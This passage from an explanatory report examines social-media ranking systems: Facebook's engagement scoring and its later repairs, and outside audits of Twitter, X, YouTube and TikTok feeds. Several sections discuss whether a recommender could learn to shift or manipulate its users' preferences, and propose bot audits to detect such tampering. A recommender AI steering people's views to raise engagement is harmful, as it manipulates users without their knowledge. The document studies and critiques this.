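
Hagey and Horwitz list the same scale except for events, which they list as 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. "Significant" meant at least about five words, or a photo or video in a message or reshare. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor based on the users' relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

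The scale did not take a comment's content into account, so a stranger's paragraph earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points whether it was abuse or praise. Many people in the survey had placed a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw it as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but a reshare with a sentence added still earned 30 points.

The experiments with extra feedback are relevant to the claim that recommenders have an incentive to change their users, because Facebook chose its weights partly by how much they would increase future posting. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, found that the company often gave very high weights to new features that it wanted people to adopt, and that the weight for live video could reach 600 times the normal level. In another set of experiments, staff showed some people's posts more often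 to randomly chosen friends, then stopped and checked whether the pairs stayed in touch. A researcher thought that Facebook might be able to make relationships closer. People planned all of this, however, so it is evidence that a company tried to change its users, not that a ranker learned to do so by itself.

### What happened to the feed

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users, while time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz describes a note from November 2019 that records gains in interactions, daily users and revenue, but also in the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. The findings on time may differ because people spent longer in the feed and less time elsewhere on Facebook, or because the effect changed over time. Staff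 also found that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and meant more to users.

In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. Data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, and concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material had amplified angry voices.

In November 2018 an employee circulated a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" The memo reported that links to BuzzFeed stories got more clicks when the posts drew more negative comments, as did links to stories from 13 other publishers. This is only a correlation, and an outrageous story might attract clicks and angry comments in any feed. But the scale gave points for comments whatever their tone, so a post that drew hostile ones would also have gained reach. By December 2019 another researcher had written that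 many things that generate engagement leave users "divided and depressed", according to CBS News.

### How creators adapt to what ranking rewards

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, had emailed a Facebook official that autumn to complain. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". He had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously enough to cite it in a memo.

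Political parties told Facebook that its new algorithm encouraged negative posts. In an internal report in April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

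All of this is testimony from people with a reason to blame someone else for their own behaviour. Other evidence is suggestive at best. A security firm, Constella Intelligence, found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but it measured from the autumn of 2017, when clashes over Catalan independence would have raised tempers under any ranking. A comparison of local American parties comes closer to isolating Facebook's effect. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, engagement with Republican pages rose sharply on Facebook by autumn 2018 but not on Twitter. One of the researchers, Kevin Reuning, cautioned that nobody could identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

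The mechanism works even if creators don't know the formula. Suppose a party's calm post would get 1,000 likes and 20 significant comments, and an attack would get 400 likes and 100 significant comments. The calm post would rank higher by likes alone, but on Facebook's scale it would score 1,600 and the attack 3,400, leaving aside the relationship multipliers. The party's staff only have to notice which posts reach more people and write more like them.

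In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) describes ranking as a selection environment for messages. He argues that ranking can gradually change the supply of information for everyone, even if studies find little short-term effect on what individual users believe.

This also complicates the measurement of amplification. Take the Polish party's estimate at face value, and suppose that ranking gives each negative post twice the exposure of a positive one:

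| | Negative share of posts in a chronological feed | Negative share in the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the party adapts | 50% | 67% |
| After the party adapts | 80% | 89% |

A researcher who compared the two feeds after the party had adapted would find a gap of 9 percentage points, down from 17. The ranking would look less harmful, even though it had caused people to see far more negative posts in both feeds. D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment can't measure this effect either, because the list of articles never changed.

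### Repairing the formula

Facebook had some warning about emoji reactions before the 2018 change. In 2017 it began to give each one five times the weight of a like. An employee suggested that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible. By 2019 data scientists had confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

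In 2018 Facebook cut all the emoji reactions, including anger, to four points, with a like worth one. In July 2019 staff proposed cutting several of them to the value of a like or to nothing. The worldwide rollout was blocked at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won. In 2020 the company cut all the reactions to 1.5 points. That September it cut the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2.

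After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users were as active as before, so the change, which staff had argued over for more than a year, apparently didn't reduce engagement. Facebook adjusted other parts of the formula at about the same time, and those adjustments may explain some of the improvement.

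The lack of a downside is less surprising given how rarely people used the "angry" button. They clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the total points from these three reactions. But they would have affected the ranking of a divisive political post much more.

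A second repair concerned reshares. Facebook's ranking included a term called downstream MSI, which raised a post's score if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Unlike X's formula, which counts only the viewer's own reactions, this term also counted reactions by people who had not yet seen the post. Suppose post A would earn 10 points from its viewer and nothing afterwards, while post B would earn 4 from its viewer but has a one in ten chance of starting a chain worth 200. B scores 4 + 0.1 × 200 = 24 and ranks first, whereas A would rank first without the downstream term.

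In early tests, lowering this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then asked Zuckerberg about extending the change. In her account of the meeting, he was open to a test but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

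That condition shows how a flawed proxy can hinder its own repair. The ranking system tried to raise MSI, and the company also used MSI as one measure for judging changes to ranking. Any fix that removed quarrels would also remove the points they earned, so it would count as a loss. The company's ranking team had concluded in early 2019 that optimising for MSI no longer helped increase the number of visits, yet a year later the company could still block a launch because of its effect on MSI.

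Changing the objective for some topics also depends on software that can recognise those topics. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, staff noted that their classifier missed many civic posts in many countries at risk of violence. They therefore planned to drop the downstream term for all content there and compare this with two hand-written rules, one that slowed fast-moving reshares and one that demoted posts far down a reshare chain. They would test each method for a month on 1% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with another 1% as a comparison group. Their measures included inflammatory content and misinformation, as well as meaningful social interactions (MSI) and visits.

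Facebook later applied a similar idea to political posts. In *Political Content in Feeds*, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on these posts and more to predicted negative feedback. People in the tests said they saw less content they did not find valuable, and the company applied the reduced weights worldwide in July 2022.

When Facebook demoted political content, politics fell from 6% of views around the 2020 election to under 3%, according to Social Media Today, which drew on documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal. But respected news publishers lost more views than outlets that users trusted less, complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell. Zuckerberg had hoped engagement would rise, but it did not. According to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content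 despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*, an internal analysis concluded that demoting politics was an inefficient way to make the site seem less political. The demotion applied to the whole topic, so it reduced the reach of good reporting along with bad.

### Foreseen, tolerated or wanted

Facebook wanted more comments and posts. At least one employee foresaw that rewarding strong reactions could promote bad content, though nothing suggests that anyone foresaw political parties changing what they posted. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, said that it had not understood how the change might backfire. After the memo of November 2018 and the party report of April 2019, the fairest description is that the company knew about the problem and tolerated it until the repairs.

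The company's speed of response to different problems supports the same conclusion. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries where they mixed MSI with more recommended video. The angry reaction's weight in the ranking reached zero 14 months after staff formally proposed the cut. By the test that Kenton and colleagues use for agency, the company adapted more readily when its ranking reduced daily use than when it spread anger. One comparison can't establish a rule, and adding video may have been an easier decision.

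Jeff Horwitz, who reported on the documents, thinks the pattern was general. In remarks published by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), he said that Facebook repeatedly refused to give up 0.1% of daily usage to cut misinformation by something like 30%. Expected criticism could also block a fix. Gizmodo described a proposed fix for highly partisan content that Facebook's public relations and policy staff appear to have stopped because they expected accusations of political bias. Public relations could also help a fix get adopted. When staff were choosing between 0 and 0.5 points for anger, they asked the communications team which would be easier to defend.

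In a statement printed in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*, Facebook's policy communications director, Lena Pietsch, said that the 2018 ranking change was meant to encourage conversations between family and friends, which research shows is better for well-being. She added that polarisation had been growing in the United States for decades before Facebook existed, and was falling in some countries where Facebook use had risen. This is a fair answer to the claim that one ranking change divided America, but it doesn't address the claim by Facebook's own researchers that the formula rewarded angry posts and that publishers and parties had noticed.

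### When the software is simply broken

Some bad results come from bugs rather than from the algorithm's objective. In March 2022, The Verge's *Facebook news feed downranking integrity bug* described a fault in Facebook's system for demoting posts. The fault affected up to half of News Feed views over several months. The reporter saw no sign of malicious intent. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, said bugs are inevitable in such a large system.

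A bug like this makes the software depart from what its engineers meant it to do, and they can fix it without deciding anything new about what to reward. The angry reaction was a different problem, because the software followed the formula exactly and managers had to agree to change it.

Facebook demoted suspect posts by cutting their scores, sometimes by half. Because the average post scored a few hundred, halving its score was usually enough to bury it. In 2019, a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Those posts stayed at the top even after their scores were halved, so the penalty was least effective against the posts that the rest of the formula scored highest. The software applied the penalty as written, but whoever wrote it had evidently not expected such high scores.

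A user who sees a run of awful posts can't tell whether the cause is a bug or a bad objective. What happens after the repair can help tell them apart. A bug should stay fixed, but if the objective rewards a kind of behaviour, people will look for other ways to supply it. Before the changes of 2020, a comment that said only "yes" or "." counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push things up the feed. Closing one such loophole still leaves people every other easy way to earn a comment.

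### Page suggestions and the lawsuits over teenagers

Facebook's staff also tested the system that suggests pages to follow by creating an account that followed official conservative pages, including those of Fox News and Donald Trump. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, the suggestions became polarising after one day and included conspiracy pages after two. This could happen without anyone intending it, because people who follow one kind of page often follow the other. A single test account can't show how many real users received or accepted such suggestions, but once staff had written up the result, Facebook could no longer call it unforeseen. The company later removed tens of thousands of pages, groups and accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory.

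More records have come out through lawsuits over young people's mental health. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (January 2026) described embarrassing documents emerging from cases in California's federal and state courts. In *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, says that Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok all deliberately designed their products to addict children and ignored the known harms.

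A Los Angeles jury considered a version of this claim in March. The plaintiff, now 20, started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers argued that Google and Meta had made both addictive on purpose and knew they were harming young people, and showed the jury internal messages from Zuckerberg and other Meta executives. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported that the jury found both companies negligent. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta and YouTube would appeal. Meta said no single app can explain a teenager's mental health, and YouTube said it is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

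Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so the verdict is closer to "foreseen and tolerated" than to "wanted". The verdict also covers the product as a whole, and a jury can find a company negligent without deciding how much harm came from the ranking and how much from endless scrolling or notifications. Jury selection began in autumn 2026 in another trial, against Meta and Snap, where endless scrolling is again among the complaints.

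Haugen's documents on teenagers have the same limitation. In Instagram's own research, 17% of teenage girls who used the app said it made eating problems worse, and 13.5% said it made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse. Instagram replied that, on 11 of 12 issues, girls who were already struggling said more often that the app helped than that it made things worse. Both results come from asking people how the app affects them, and neither isolates the recommender's effect.

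### How people selected the records

These documents are not a random sample, because Haugen chose them and journalists then picked out the most newsworthy. Horwitz told Tech Policy Press that Haugen took many from parts of the company where she had no direct experience. When Gizmodo set out to publish the collection, it redacted the documents and released them in batches on the advice of outside experts, as Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues explain in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. Many of the employees who wrote the documents worked on integrity teams, whose job was to find problems.

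In court, each side presents the evidence that helps its case and tries to keep out the rest. Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears* reported that a federal judge called the number of Meta's requests to seal documents "shocking", and said she would probably deny most requests from both sides to limit the evidence. A large number of damning memos therefore doesn't reliably show how often Facebook's ranking went wrong, or how Facebook compares with companies whose staff leaked nothing.

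The records are much better evidence of who knew what, and when. A dated memo about a rejected fix shows that someone had proposed the fix by that date, and its author was writing for colleagues and had no reason to expect publication. But Stepanov's memo is her account of what Zuckerberg said, and he may have had reasons he didn't give her.

The records are weakest on the size of effects. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (2021) asked whether Facebook had more detailed analyses of its experiments, including research designs and statistical appendices. "Unaffected" activity could mean that Facebook ruled out a drop of 0.1%, or only that it failed to detect one of 2%. The difference matters because Facebook reportedly turned down fixes over effects of 0.1%.

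## What outside audits of live recommenders find

Outside researchers rarely see a platform's own experiments, so they audit its recommender by recording what it shows in live feeds. Some ask users to share what appears on their screens, and others run automated accounts, called sock puppets, that behave like people with particular interests. The researchers then compare the recorded feed with a baseline, and their choice of baseline can decide the result.

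### One feed, several baselines

Suppose the accounts someone follows have published 100 posts since yesterday, and 20 of them attack political opponents. The ranked feed shows 10 of the 100 posts, including 4 attacks, so attacks make up 40% of the feed.

| Baseline | Share of attacks in the baseline | Result for the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed of the same accounts | 20% | Twice as many attacks |
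| Posts the user says they want | 10% | Four times as many |
| Posts the user finds through searches and links from other sites | 60% | A third fewer |

The ranking amplifies attacks by the first two baselines and moderates the user's diet by the third. All three statements are true.

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, used a version of the first baseline. They divided the share of a group's posts that reached the user's screen by the same share for everyone the user follows:

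amplification = (share of the group's posts shown ÷ share of all followed accounts' posts shown − 1) × 100%

In the example, the feed shows 20% of the attacks and 10% of all posts, so the amplification is 100%. An amplification of 0% means the feed shows the same share of the group's posts as of all posts.

The recommender influences all of these baselines. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them, and creators post what the ranking promotes, so past rankings affect what appears in a chronological feed. People may also search for things they first saw in the feed.

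What users say they want from a feed depends on what they are asked. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes young adults who judged a feed as a whole, for instance by its balance of perspectives. A survey that asks about one post at a time can't measure those judgments.

### Twitter's old ranking

Two audits of Twitter describe a ranking system that X has since replaced, but they still show how much an audit's findings depend on the baseline used.

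*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) compared the reach of politicians' posts under Twitter's ranking with their reach in a random group of nearly two million daily users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. Outsiders can seldom get such a baseline. In six of seven countries, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

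According to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*, the amplification in Canada was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, and in Britain it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The Conservatives' advantage over their rivals was therefore a factor of 1.87 in Canada (2.67 ÷ 1.43) and 1.30 in Britain. The pattern was significant for parties as groups but not for individual politicians.

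In the United States, the ranking also favoured right-leaning news sources. But Huszár and colleagues found no evidence that it amplified the far left or far right more than moderates, which counts against the popular idea that engagement ranking always favours extremes. They did not establish why the right gained. Twitter may not have intended this, since a formula that rewards reactions would have the same effect if right-wing posts drew more of them.

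Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, added what users said they wanted to see as a second baseline. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each post, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it.

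The effects below are in standard deviations, relative to the chronological feed:

| Outcome | Effect of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

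Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. So the ranking raised use while showing people political posts they wanted less than those in the chronological feed, as one would expect from a poor proxy. But the proxy did not fail everywhere, since people slightly preferred the ranked feed's posts overall.

Twitter selects rankings that bring people back, and Milli and colleagues assumed that pleasant feelings would do this. They therefore expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

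The researchers next built each person a feed from the ten posts they said they most wanted, out of roughly twenty. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than the engagement ranking. Most of the reduction came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell much further without narrowing the feed towards the reader's own side. With only twenty posts to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, the exercise can't show what a platform would find if it searched millions of posts for those people say they want.

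The figures may not hold for all of Twitter, because the participants were younger and more often Democrats than its users in general. They also rated posts one at a time in a survey, where people pay more attention than they do when scrolling. When GPT-4, a language model, labelled the content of the same posts, the results were broadly similar, so the differences are unlikely to come only from readers' political biases.

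### X and its users' values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked whether X promotes posts that express what its users care about. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz’s 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected their For You feed and their Following feed, which holds posts from accounts they had chosen. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

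The researchers estimated how the values expressed in a post from a followed account affected its likelihood of appearing in the For You feed. The likelihood rose most for posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and fell for posts about caring, dependability and concern for others.

The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking of values in the feed, using a rank correlation. This is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The posts available from followed accounts scored 0.30, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited their values. X's amplification of those posts scored −0.15, which means that, on average, X's ranking of posts worked mildly against people's choices.

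| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| X's amplification, main study | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| X's amplification, replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Amplification as users perceived it | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The preregistered replication found the same gap between the parties, but the Republican correlation was slightly positive, so the finding that X works against its users' values is secure only for Democrats. These correlations are all weak. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users configured a feed according to their values, and its order was unrelated to that of their engagement feed.

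Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause, because people mostly like and repost things they agree with but also reply to argue. If X treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the person more posts of the same kind, giving them more to argue with. Democrats replied to posts that were further from their values, which would explain the gap between the parties.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, so this explanation holds only if X gives them a large weight. The researchers used weights from code that Twitter published in 2023, in which a predicted reply could count for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If we treat all other interactions as likes for simplicity, replies would supply about two-thirds of the points (6.8 × 27 = 184, against 93 for the rest). With the weights X published in August 2026, where a reply counts for ten times as much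 as a like, they would supply about 42%. Nobody outside the company knew which weights X was using in autumn 2024, when the researchers collected the feeds.

The evidence about replies is also limited, because only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 labelled interactions, which came from 149 people, were replies. The partisan gap may have a simpler explanation. If the ranking favoured posts about tradition and security for everyone, it would suit Republicans better regardless of who replied to what, producing much the same gap. Likes, reposts and replies across the platform did fit Republicans' values better. Epstein and colleagues say their mechanism still needs a causal test.

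Some summaries claimed more than the paper did. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, which helped fund the research, stated that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The data suggest the opposite for likes and reposts, which were much more common than replies.

The best support for the reply explanation came from Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quoted his post on "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke people to anger. He wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor" and that the company had known it. He also said that the algorithm no longer favoured replies, explaining that in July X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which had cut ragebait by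 an order of magnitude.

The published code only partly supports this. The reply weight for mutuals' posts rose fourfold, by 15 points, but replies to strangers' posts still earned far more than likes. X therefore still rewarded replies, but had changed whose posts benefited most from them. Bier gave no data for the fall in ragebait, and X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. His remarks do mean that the feed has changed since the audit.

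### The dispute over YouTube

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". As *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* recounts, she described how videos of Donald Trump led to recommendations of white supremacists and Holocaust deniers, and videos of Bernie Sanders to left-wing conspiracy theories. Many early researchers also saw a problem. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, lists seven studies of pathways to extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender.

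YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and said that watch time from recommendations of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation had fallen by half. The main evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers dates from after that change.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) followed 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. A browser extension recorded the videos they watched and, unlike earlier browsing data, the recommendations YouTube displayed beside them. Experts had compiled lists of "extremist" channels, such as former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's, and of "alternative" channels, a broad group in which Joe Rogan's was the most prominent.

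Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and only 6% watched any from an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Most views of both kinds of video came from people who subscribed to a channel of the same type. People who had scored high on hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier watched far more of both. About half of the views followed a visit to another site, a share only slightly higher than for mainstream news.

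To count "rabbit holes", Chen and colleagues applied four conditions in turn:

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It took them to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

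The last row represents a small share of viewing but a larger share of people. Three per cent of YouTube's more than 250 million American users would be over seven million people, though the sample includes only people who used certain desktop browsers and agreed to install the extension.

The conditions also treat a subscription as the user's own choice, so the count excludes anyone who subscribed because of an earlier recommendation. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* similarly notes that the subscription data don't rule out that recommendations first introduced these viewers to the channels. Chen and colleagues accept that some people may have been radicalised before 2019, and call their count a lower bound.

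Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the effect of users' choices from the effect of the recommender. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead. One always took the top recommendation in the sidebar beside the video, one picked at random from that sidebar, and one picked at random from the home page.

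On average, the accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the account that copied a real person's viewing. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Results were similar for far-left viewers.

In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist watched. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the home page but made no difference to the sidebar.

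The comparison shows less than the word "moderating" suggests. If a far-right viewer chooses far-right videos 60% of the time and YouTube offers them 30% of the time, YouTube moderates that person's viewing while still offering far more of these videos than it would offer a newcomer. The copied history also reflects past recommendations as well as preference, because the person chose many of those videos from recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues can show that blindly following YouTube's recommendations would not have made these viewers more extreme over the next 60 videos, but they cannot show how the viewers came to watch such videos.

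*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* used sock puppet accounts that followed trails of recommendations, and found a similar result. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for accounts trained on very left-wing videos, and from 0.77 to 0.79 for those trained on very right-wing ones. YouTube recommended videos that were, on average, only slightly more extreme than those the accounts had already watched.

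These results make a strong rabbit-hole effect on YouTube after 2019 unlikely. They can't show what happened before then, because nobody outside the company can rerun the old recommender. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and covered only desktop use.

### How quickly TikTok adapts

TikTok relies less on subscriptions, so its auditors have focused on how the feed responds to behaviour. In *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), researchers gave bots different interests and found that TikTok strongly amplified videos matching those interests, usually within the first 200 videos. Hashtags became less varied as amplification increased.

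Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether TikTok users can undo an interest the recommender has learned. They worked out how to clone an account by replaying its viewing history, so that they could compare different behaviour from the same starting point. For each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting), they used accounts to signal interest in the topic over 200 videos. Some clones then skipped every video about it, while others watched each one and marked it "Not Interested". After another 200 videos, half of the clones began watching the topic again.

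Both signals reduced the topic's share of the feed. "Not Interested" usually worked better, though TikTok hides it behind the share menu or a long press. When clones went back to watching videos on the topic, it often took over the feed again, more so for cooking and fitness than for betting.

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. Someone who has returned to cooking videos would probably call it personalisation, but for a person trying to give up gambling, a few lapses would outweigh 200 videos' worth of refusals. The feed treats what people do now as what they want, and an earlier explicit request did little to protect the clones from that.

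*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest political audit of TikTok. The researchers set up 21 new accounts a week on separate phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Partisan accounts first watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then whatever TikTok recommended. Over 27 weeks, 323 of the 567 planned runs succeeded, and the accounts watched more than 280,000 recommended videos.

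Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that agreed with their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats. These attacks made up 14.2% of Democratic accounts' partisan recommendations, while attacks on Republicans made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts received.

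Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether popularity could explain the gap. They built 48 models that chose recommendations using only public metrics such as likes, comments, views and follower counts. The skew on TikTok was larger than these models predicted.

This does not show that TikTok has a partisan objective. The figures that matter most to its ranking, such as how long each kind of viewer watches, are not public, and they could favour one side even if likes do not. The training videos also differed: eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators, whose fans may have different tastes. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, which made up about a quarter of the recommendations. They say they can't tell whether the cause is a rule, the supply of videos or something else.

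The direction of such skews also varies between platforms. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* describes an audit with 360 bots that found the opposite lean to that on Twitter and TikTok. The methods differ, but the contrast makes it harder to argue that ranking for engagement inherently favours one party. Audiences and the supply of videos probably matter more.

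### Inferring an objective from outside

Testing the claim that engagement is a poor proxy for what people want requires a measure of what they want, and only surveys can supply one. Surveys are less reliable for finding out what a feed does. When Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, Republicans more often reported a shift towards their own side, which agrees with the audit. But participants in Epstein and colleagues' study overestimated how well X suited their values. Also, if a feed has already changed what people want, their answers will make it look well aligned.

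Donated data come from people with real habits and long histories. Zannetou et al. (2024) obtained TikTok users' records by having the users request them under their right of access in European data protection law. Such records can show that someone watched more extreme videos over time, but not what the same person would have watched with a different recommender. Hosseinmardi and colleagues supply part of that comparison by running a copy of a user's history on an automated account.

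Automated accounts give auditors the most control, but their results are easy to overinterpret. Suppose an auditor creates two identical accounts on X, has one reply to angry posts, and finds that its feed gets angrier. This doesn't show that X's ranking formula rewards replies, because the model may instead be using them to predict other behaviour, such as how long the person will linger. The feed could get angrier even if the formula gave replies no weight. Only the platform can distinguish the two explanations, because doing so requires changing that weight.

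Audits with clones come closer to Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system adapts. Kaplan and colleagues changed how the "user" responded, and the feed changed too. However, a model that reads each account's recent history could change the feed without being retrained, and this probably explains a shift within 30 videos. A few hundred bots also supply far too little of the training data to alter what the model learns about people in general.

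Bots could help detect user tampering even though they have no opinions to change. If a recommender had learned from real people that showing hostile posts first increased engagement later, it would probably try the same sequence on a bot that resembled those people. An auditor could look for a run of posts that the account would be expected to ignore, given its history, followed by a return to its favourites, and check whether this happened to some types of user and not others. Ordinary exploration would produce some runs like this, so the auditor would need many accounts of each type.

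The audits described here were not designed to find such a sequence. The two YouTube studies come closest because they tracked slant step by step. They found almost no drift as the accounts kept watching, which is evidence against a steep, general push towards extremes within a session. Both studies could have missed a recommender that shifted people slightly over a year, or one that shifted only a few susceptible people.

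## How platforms change the objective

A platform's engineers can change the recommender's objective and test the old and new versions on millions of people, whereas an outside auditor can only change how an account behaves and watch how the feed responds. Engineers usually prefer changing the objective to ruling on individual items because there are too many items. YouTube's recommender sorts through billions of videos, as Cristos Goodrow wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). A rule also covers only the cases its author thought of. If a company bans one kind of misleading thumbnail, a ranker that rewards clicks will promote the next kind that works, whereas no longer rewarding empty clicks removes the advantage of both.

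### The usual steps

A recent change to Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, followed the whole procedure. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes it:

1. Name the outcome wanted. Meta, Facebook's parent company, wanted to show people videos that matched their interests, which likes and watch time did not reliably reveal.
2. Find a measure. Meta asked randomly chosen viewers how well the video they had just seen matched their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.
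3. Train a model to predict it. Very few viewers answer such questions, so Meta trained a small model to estimate the answer for any viewer and video, using the main model's predictions of likes, watch time and so on as inputs.
4. Add the prediction to the score. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost, and those with a low one lose ground.
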